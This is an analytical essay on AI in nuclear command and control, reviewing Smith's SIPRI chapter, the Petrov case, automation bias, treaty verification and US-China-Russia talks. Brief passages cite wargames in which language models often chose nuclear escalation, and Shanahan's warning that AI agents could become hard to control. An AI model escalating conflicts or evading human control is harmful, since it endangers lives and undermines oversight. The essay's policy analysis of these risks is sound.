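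The weak step in Smith's argument is from faster data processing to faster decisions. A president's time to decide depends on how long the missiles take to arrive, which is about half an hour between Russia and the United States and less from a submarine near the coast. If software interpreted the radar data in one minute instead of five, the president would have four more minutes to think. AI shortens the decision only if somebody uses the saved time to act sooner, and Smith did not explain why anyone would.

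Researchers suggested in a later SIPRI report on governing AI in nuclear forces that a state afraid of falling behind might automate more of its forces and plan to launch as soon as it detected an attack. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of the command in charge of US nuclear forces, told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". He added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. His testimony is good evidence that the pressure Smith described exists, but not that it has shortened any nuclear decision.

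Smith illustrated the danger of speed with the story of Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty in September 1983 at the command centre of the Soviet early-warning system, south of Moscow. DW's *Risk of nuclear war grows amid new arms race* (2025) recounted that the system reported the launch of one American missile, followed by four more. Relations were very tense because Soviet air defences had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks before. Petrov did not fully trust the software, and he thought it illogical for the United States to start a nuclear war with five missiles. He took it for a false alarm and did not report an attack. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), the system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles. Petrov received an official reprimand for not following protocol.

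Smith asked whether future Petrovs and their superiors would have the time and opportunity to decide, and whether the emphasis on speed would leave them any place in the process.

Smith's question is a good one, but the Petrov case is weaker evidence than he suggested. He wrote that Petrov's doubts saved humanity from nuclear catastrophe, then conceded that nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done with the report. The software was also not AI in the modern sense. Early-warning systems have long followed fixed rules written by developers and passed the results to people for checking. Better software might have rejected the alarm by comparing the satellite data with ground radar, which showed no missiles. The airliner, which Smith mentioned only as background, is an example of human judgement failing, because people decided to shoot it down, killing all 269 on board.

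Herbert Lin, a researcher on technology and security at Stanford University, gives a better example in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025). In November 1979, somebody loaded a training tape into an American warning computer by mistake. Lin argued that an AI system that had to combine all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains the same data as a real attack. Only somebody who looked beyond the data could discover the error. Petrov also looked beyond the data when he considered how an American president would begin a war.

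Chernavskikh and Palayer similarly argued that AI may be excellent at working out where a missile will land, because that depends on physics, but is much less reliable at inferring what an enemy intends. They also mentioned wargames in which Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that language models often chose to escalate. Those models are now so old that the result is a poor guide to current ones.

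How long a future Petrov would have to judge a warning also depends on how a country keeps its weapons, which Smith did not discuss. SIPRI counted around 2,100 warheads on high alert in January 2025, nearly all of them Russian or American. Both countries can launch within minutes, before incoming warheads destroy their missiles on the ground. France has no policy of launching before incoming warheads land, and China and India have usually stored their warheads apart from their missiles, although China may have begun to keep some on missiles in peacetime. A false alarm is less dangerous in a country that cannot launch immediately. Lin pointed out that the United States could reduce the danger from false alarms, with or without AI, by giving up its silo-based missiles, though he did not say whether it should.

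### AI outside the launch decision

Lin also wrote that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch nuclear weapons, and he called the idea of giving the launch codes to ChatGPT a misleading caricature. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argued more broadly that using nuclear weapons will always be a decision about politics and war, so AI will not take the role that films and studies imagine for it. This is a reasonable argument about the launch order, but Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his job was to tell others whether an attack was under way.

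Lin imagined a chain of command in which AI does all of that work, from reading the sensors to making a confident recommendation, and only the national leader is human. This would satisfy a promise to keep a human "in the loop", but the leader would have no other source of information. People also often trust a computer's conclusions more than they should, a tendency called automation bias. Lin answers Smith's question better than Smith did, by showing how Petrov's job could disappear without anyone handing the launch decision to a machine.

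Lin thought AI could have some uses in nuclear forces, such as helping to screen the people who work with the weapons and to control access to them. He considered a use less risky when, among other conditions, the stakes are low, people have enough time to review the results, and there is a clear way to tell whether the results are right. Software that predicts which parts of a missile will wear out fits all three conditions well, unlike attack warning, where the stakes are as high as they can be, people have only minutes to check, and they may not be certain an attack is real until the first explosion.

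Lin was more pessimistic than Smith about agreed limits, and concluded that nobody could verify a treaty limiting AI in nuclear command and control. Satellites can watch a country dig silos or build submarines, but inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing unless they see the code running on it, and a determined government could easily disguise the code's purpose. Smith had argued that counting warheads would not be enough, but by Lin's reasoning there may be no substitute when the limits concern AI.

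Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, was more worried about AI that has no formal connection to nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. That is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony, which Shanahan himself quoted, unless he meant "directly" very narrowly. But he considered indirect use almost certain. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary networks and sensors feed into them or could.

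An error could spread far through these connections. For example, an image-recognition program might miscount the vehicles leaving an enemy missile base. A language model might then summarise the program's report for an analyst, and the summary could become one line in a briefing on whether the enemy is preparing to attack. The president might never learn that AI was involved. Shanahan wanted officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, which seems a sensible rule that would take little effort to follow. He argued from experience and reasoning, however, and gave no example of such an error reaching a nuclear decision.

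AI used in a conventional war has affected nuclear forces at least once. Chernavskikh and Palayer reported that Ukraine had used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian bomber bases and early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerial attacks that might lead it to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so the case is evidence that such attacks can reach nuclear forces without causing a nuclear war. It is unclear how much the AI added to what ordinary drones could have done.

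Smith cited Chernavskikh's 2024 SIPRI paper on the risks of AI but left out most of its caution. Chernavskikh wrote that armies would not inevitably adopt advanced AI and gave many reasons they might hesitate. The models made confident mistakes, their reasoning was hard to trace, attackers could corrupt their data, and they were difficult to connect to old military systems. Researchers at Russia's defence ministry saw such problems as a major obstacle to using AI in the country's missile forces.

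Models have improved greatly since September 2024, so the point about mistakes is weaker now. The lack of real nuclear crises to train them on is harder to fix. The News (2026), reporting on the next Yearbook, described AI in nuclear command as apparently limited to support work such as maintenance and monitoring. Smith's central claim about AI in 2025, that it will speed up nuclear decisions, is still a forecast.

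Smith's chapter describes a danger that comes from people adopting a useful tool carelessly and then rushing their decisions. It does not discuss AI systems escaping human control. Shanahan came closer to that subject when he warned about AI agents, which can act on their own initiative across networks and may become hard to predict or control.

### The "doomsday" quotation

Smith's most dramatic remark about AI was a warning that the world would be "approaching true doomsday scenarios" if AI ever took over the launch decision. The remark is not in the Yearbook's introduction, although some newspapers and broadcasters attributed it to that chapter. NDTV's *AI For Nuclear Launch Decision Is "True Doomsday Scenario"* (2025) gave the introduction as the source, as did Mukherjee (2025) in *AI and Nuclear Weapons?*, an article for the Indian news site NewsX that used the words twice.

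Smith made the remark in an interview for AFP's *World faces new nuclear arms race, researchers warn* (2025), saying that if freedom from the danger of nuclear war were left in the hands of an AI, "we would be close to the doomsday scenarios". Free Malaysia Today (2025) carried the AFP story with the same wording. The Indian versions therefore have the wrong source and altered wording, perhaps because the remark was translated and then translated back.

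SIPRI's press release quotes Smith as warning of an arms race with "much more risk and uncertainty than the last one". DW attributed part of that phrase to Smith's introduction, where it does not appear. The press release also describes AI and the other technologies as already "radically redefining" nuclear deterrence and defence, while Smith mostly wrote about what they could do.

Smith also took a firmer position in the interviews than in the chapter. He told AFP that full automation was a step "that must never be taken", and he told DW that there had to be a "red line" against AI making the decision to launch. He drew no such line in the chapter, where the closest he came was asking whether a future Petrov would have any part in the decision.

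## Smith's proposals of 2025 and events since

The last seven pages of Smith's 2025 introduction are about politics and do not mention AI. He proposed remedies for nuclear danger in general but did not say which would help with the new technologies he had just described.

### Great powers and smaller ones

Smith used "world order" to mean the arrangement of international relations through institutions, treaties, laws and norms. He thought its poor condition was part of the nuclear problem, because none of the three great powers was committed to upholding it. China was rising, Russia was declining, and the United States under Trump was "a profoundly disaffected power". All three wanted to be free of agreed rules whenever they were inconvenient. Smith thought the order's weaknesses had been developing for at least two decades, and he did not attribute them all to Trump. Double standards among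 the order's supposed defenders, most obviously over war crimes and national sovereignty, had emboldened governments that object to general norms.

Small and medium powers have more to gain from rules. They could each follow one great power instead, but many would then have to sacrifice priorities such as climate action. Smith advised them to form coalitions on specific problems, with different members for each. He also thought that the habit of requiring consensus gave too much power to holdouts, and that on some issues the other states could safely go ahead. He argued that if China and the European Union agreed on radical cuts in emissions, other countries would join them.

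The climate example works because such a coalition can include some of the largest emitters. A nuclear coalition without the great powers would have few weapons to give up. Smith accepted this and wrote that only the three great powers could resume reducing the world's nuclear arsenal. He did not discuss whether coalitions could limit military AI, but a treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would have the same weakness.

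### Balancing three arsenals

Trump wanted China to join any new nuclear agreement. Smith saw some sense in this, with China's arsenal growing, but he expected it to make negotiations much harder. Balancing two sides is complicated enough, he wrote, and with three the geometry "becomes fiendish". The United States is unlikely to accept two adversaries having a combined arsenal much larger than its own. China and Russia will probably refuse to be counted as one side, and neither will want the United States to have a significantly larger arsenal than it does.

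New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads can illustrate the problem, although the calculation is not Smith's and the figures are not anyone's proposals. If each of the three countries may deploy 1,550, the United States faces a combined 3,100 Russian and Chinese warheads. If the United States may deploy 3,100 to match that total, it has twice as many as either Russia or China. Whatever the limits, if Russia and China each insist on at least as many warheads as the United States, together they have at least twice as many, so the United States cannot match their combined total unless all three countries have none.

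Smith's words "seriously" and "significantly" leave some room for compromise. Suppose Russia and China may deploy 1,550 warheads each and the United States 2,192. Russia and China together would then have 41 per cent more than the United States, which would have 41 per cent more than either of them. Under any three-way agreement, at least one government has to accept a disadvantage of 41 per cent or more, by its own way of counting.

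A limit of 1,550 warheads would also do little to restrain China. SIPRI had reported projections that China's whole arsenal could reach as many as 1,500 warheads by 2035, so China could build at the highest projected rate for a decade and still comply.

Smith cited the Five-Power naval treaty of 1922 as a precedent for a deal among several powers. It capped the total tonnage of capital ships, the largest warships, at about 500,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 300,000 for Japan, and 200,000 each for France and Italy. He thought the parallel was limited, because those five countries had just won a war as allies. Today China and the United States are adversaries, Russia and the United States alternate between hostility and limited cooperation, and China and Russia mostly cooperate but have different aims.

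Smith left out the treaty's later history, which is not encouraging either. The navies competed in building cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Japan came to resent its smaller share and left at the end of 1936. Both problems could easily recur under a treaty that gave three nuclear powers unequal numbers of warheads and ignored their other weapons.

The other nuclear-armed states complicate matters further. Smith suggested that Russia might want to count British and French warheads with the American ones, and that China might raise India's, which would bring in Pakistan.

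### Two tracks

Smith recommended two tracks. The first was to take Trump's talk of nuclear reductions seriously. Experts were puzzled about what Trump meant, but Smith thought that such a strong and repeated preference might open the subject to discussion. He added that Trump might fail, might not mean it, or might mean it in a way that China and Russia could not accept. This was reasonable advice to diplomats, but as a forecast it allows for almost any outcome.

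The second track was public understanding. The public had become less aware of nuclear danger since the cold war, and younger generations had grown up with less reason to worry about it. Smith wanted people generally to understand that nuclear weapons "do not buy security", and he wanted diplomats to have more training in arms control. These changes would make small first steps possible: hotlines, transparency, no first use (a promise not to use nuclear weapons first) and nuclear-weapon-free zones (regions whose states agree to keep the weapons out). An informed public could then press the great powers to cut their arsenals.

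Of these proposals, hotlines would do the most to reduce the risks from AI. If software indicated an attack, a president could call the other government before responding, provided there was time and the president believed the answer. Transparency would help if governments disclosed how they use AI in their nuclear forces, but Smith did not specify this.

A promise of no first use would reduce the danger from false alarms only if governments also gave up their plans to launch before incoming warheads land. If Petrov had reported an attack in 1983, his superiors would have thought that the United States had already struck, so such a promise would not have stopped them from retaliating. Nuclear-weapon-free zones have other merits, but they do not affect the software in Moscow, Washington or Beijing.

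### From Lima to Shenzhen

Smith's chapter does not mention the most direct commitment that existed on AI and nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan welcomed this as an opening move but noted that it was not binding and that AI's influence on the information leaders receive remained a more complex problem.

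Even the simple principle had been disputed before. The draft of an American-led declaration on military AI in 2023 included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, but the final version did not. In the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) explained that officials from states without nuclear weapons had questioned the sentence because they feared it might make a human decision to use the weapons seem legitimate.

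New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that, for the first time since 1972, no treaty limited strategic nuclear weapons. Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's central limits while the two countries worked out a new agreement, but Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a new era of arms control that would include China. Half a year later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow and Washington were not in dialogue on arms control.

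The problem of three-way parity helps to explain the American position, because a limit on two countries becomes less attractive to one of them as a third builds up. But the United States could have accepted Putin's offer and still sought a deal with China, and refusing the offer left both American and Russian forces without a limit.

AI was a more promising subject. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, urged Trump and Xi to use their September meeting in Washington to start talks on nuclear risks and on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents after the summit. The channel is similar to the hotlines that Smith wanted.

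Two months later, Russia, China and the United States were reportedly discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. According to the Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), which cited the South China Morning Post, negotiators were looking for areas of possible agreement after Ukraine and Korea had largely dropped off the agenda.

Trump, Xi and Putin met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their declaration said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association called this useful but far from sufficient. The three countries, together with Britain and France, had used the same sentence in 2022, when they also spoke of a world without nuclear weapons. The five have held a formal dialogue on nuclear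 matters since 2010, without tangible results on disarmament. The Association's account of the declaration does not mention AI.

What Trump and Xi agreed about AI in Shenzhen is less clear. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), no written statement from the talks included this. If Bessent was right, the new understanding covers far more than the one reached in Lima, but the White House included the Lima commitment in its published account of that meeting.

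The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds yet for early three-way talks on nuclear disarmament, as RT's *Рябков* (2026) reported. Smith was right that Trump might get the subject onto the agenda, but there were still no negotiations by December.

The second track saw some progress in July 2026, when more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates and scientists, met in Rome to discuss AI and nuclear war. They adopted a declaration, which the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) describes. Such meetings attract attention, but Smith hoped for a change in what ordinary people know and ask of their governments, which is much harder to achieve.

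### SIPRI after Smith

Su and colleagues published their report in October 2025, a month after Smith left, and their proposals are much more specific than his. They wanted a goal that governments could reach soon, and suggested an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, none of which is known to be in operation yet. To prevent evasion, the ban might have to cover autonomous craft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons.

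This is a sensible ban, but it may be harder to achieve than they hoped. Russia would probably have to give up its Poseidon drone or argue that it is not autonomous. Armies would also resist a rule that covered large conventional drones merely because they could carry a nuclear warhead.

Su and colleagues also suggested hotlines for incidents involving AI, which they thought could be particularly useful to India and Pakistan. If one country's drone strayed towards the other's missile base, for example, its government could explain that the drone had malfunctioned. They wanted each nuclear-armed state to publish its approach to AI in nuclear weapons, and suggested a shutdown mechanism to protect against unintended use. They thought a new forum for these subjects was unrealistic and preferred to use existing meetings. But each of those has gaps. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, does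 not include India, Pakistan or Israel.

Their most useful idea is to regulate behaviour. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent incidents between their ships and aircraft at sea, without limiting how many either side had. Similar rules could cover what AI-enabled drones may do near another country's submarines. This partly avoids Lin's objection about verification, because a navy can observe how a drone moves without reading its code. Such rules would not help with software inside a command centre, because outsiders never see how it behaves.

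Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, later went further and proposed independent audits and automated "firebreaks" to stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Governments would probably accept firebreaks more readily than auditors, because nuclear command is among their most closely guarded secrets.

In *Reflections on the challenges of systemic disruption*, Smith's successor, Haggag (2026), cited Smith's chapter on the fraying of world order and argued that disorder was now giving way to disruption and, in some areas, breakdown. He called the end of New START a breakdown and stressed the loss of information as well as limits. Without inspections and data exchanges, he argued, governments will know less about each other's forces and plan for the worst. Most of that information had already been lost before the treaty ended. Inspections stopped in 2020 because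 of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia ended its data exchanges when it suspended its participation in 2023.

Haggag had less confidence in smaller powers. He observed that when states such as Qatar, Egypt and Türkiye mediated in wars, they had to adapt to the short-term deal-making that Trump imposed. This is some evidence against Smith's hope that smaller powers could keep an agreed order working by themselves. But Haggag has not given up on them, and in a commentary for SIPRI he called on Europe's leaders to do more for arms control.

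Haggag also discussed AI mainly in conventional war. He said it has greatly sped up fighting and reduced human oversight, and his clearest example was Israel's use of AI to find many more targets in Gaza. Smith had feared similar effects on nuclear decisions, but Haggag did not discuss AI in nuclear command. He was more concerned that precise conventional missiles and drones can now threaten nuclear forces, and he wanted researchers to study limits on the number, range and payload of conventional missiles.

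One of Haggag's questions for future research is whether the great powers could negotiate in separate formats. Separate United States treaties with Russia and China might well be easier to negotiate than a single treaty among all three. But American planners would still add the two rivals' warheads together, so the parity problem would remain.

### Verification and the case against AI treaties

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, rejected agreements on AI altogether. They wrote for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argued that China wants such agreements because it is behind in AI and intends to cheat, while American courts and institutions would hold the United States to its promises. They pointed to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance.

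Dodge and Hochberg also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a kind of weapon that inspectors can count. The same model can write a legal brief and then help with a fraudulent email campaign, with "no inspectable change in inventory". They wanted the United States to move as fast as possible and deny its rivals the advanced chips, manufacturing tools and expertise on which AI depends. They disclosed that Claude largely wrote the section containing the argument about verification. Its ideas came from a conversation between one of them and the model.

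The argument about verification is strong against a treaty limiting how capable a country's AI may become, but weaker against SIPRI's proposals, which concern particular uses. A ban on autonomous nuclear weapons does not require counting AI models, and a hotline requires hardly any verification. A promise that humans will make the launch decision is difficult to check, but a government has its own reasons to keep it, since no leader wants to lose control of the country's nuclear weapons.

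Their alternative also has a verification problem. They want to control both chips that are already abroad and access to computing over the internet, but they admit that current enforcement has many gaps. If governments could track chips well enough to enforce export controls, they could use some of the same methods to check compliance with a treaty.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, who also doubted that nuclear arms control could serve as a model for AI. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons and kept tight control of them. The organisers concluded that countries should build norms and confidence gradually. They also found that policymakers often do not understand current models and that AI developers often do not understand nuclear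 operations. This supports Smith's call for better-trained diplomats, although he was thinking of nuclear arms control rather than software.

AI might be more useful as a tool for checking treaties than as the subject of one. In *Inspections without Inspectors*, Morić and Korda (2025) proposed verifying nuclear agreements by "cooperative technical means". Countries already watch each other's forces by satellite. Under a cooperative arrangement, the country being observed would make this easier, for example by opening a missile silo at an agreed time while the other side's satellite passed overhead. Image-recognition software could then help analysts search large numbers of pictures for changes.

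The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), described a version that does not need a treaty. A state would make a commitment on its own and let others check it with commercial satellites and other public sources.

These ideas suit a period when governments will not admit each other's inspectors. Verification is also a fairly safe use of AI by Lin's standards, because analysts usually have time to check the result and a mistake would probably lead to a diplomatic complaint.

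But satellites cannot do everything inspectors did. A missile can carry several warheads under its nose cone, and a photograph of the silo does not show how many. New START inspectors could choose a single missile at a base and check the number of warheads on it, as the Federation of American Scientists has explained. Without the treaty, the United States and Russia could each add hundreds of warheads to the missiles they already have, and better image analysis would not reveal it.
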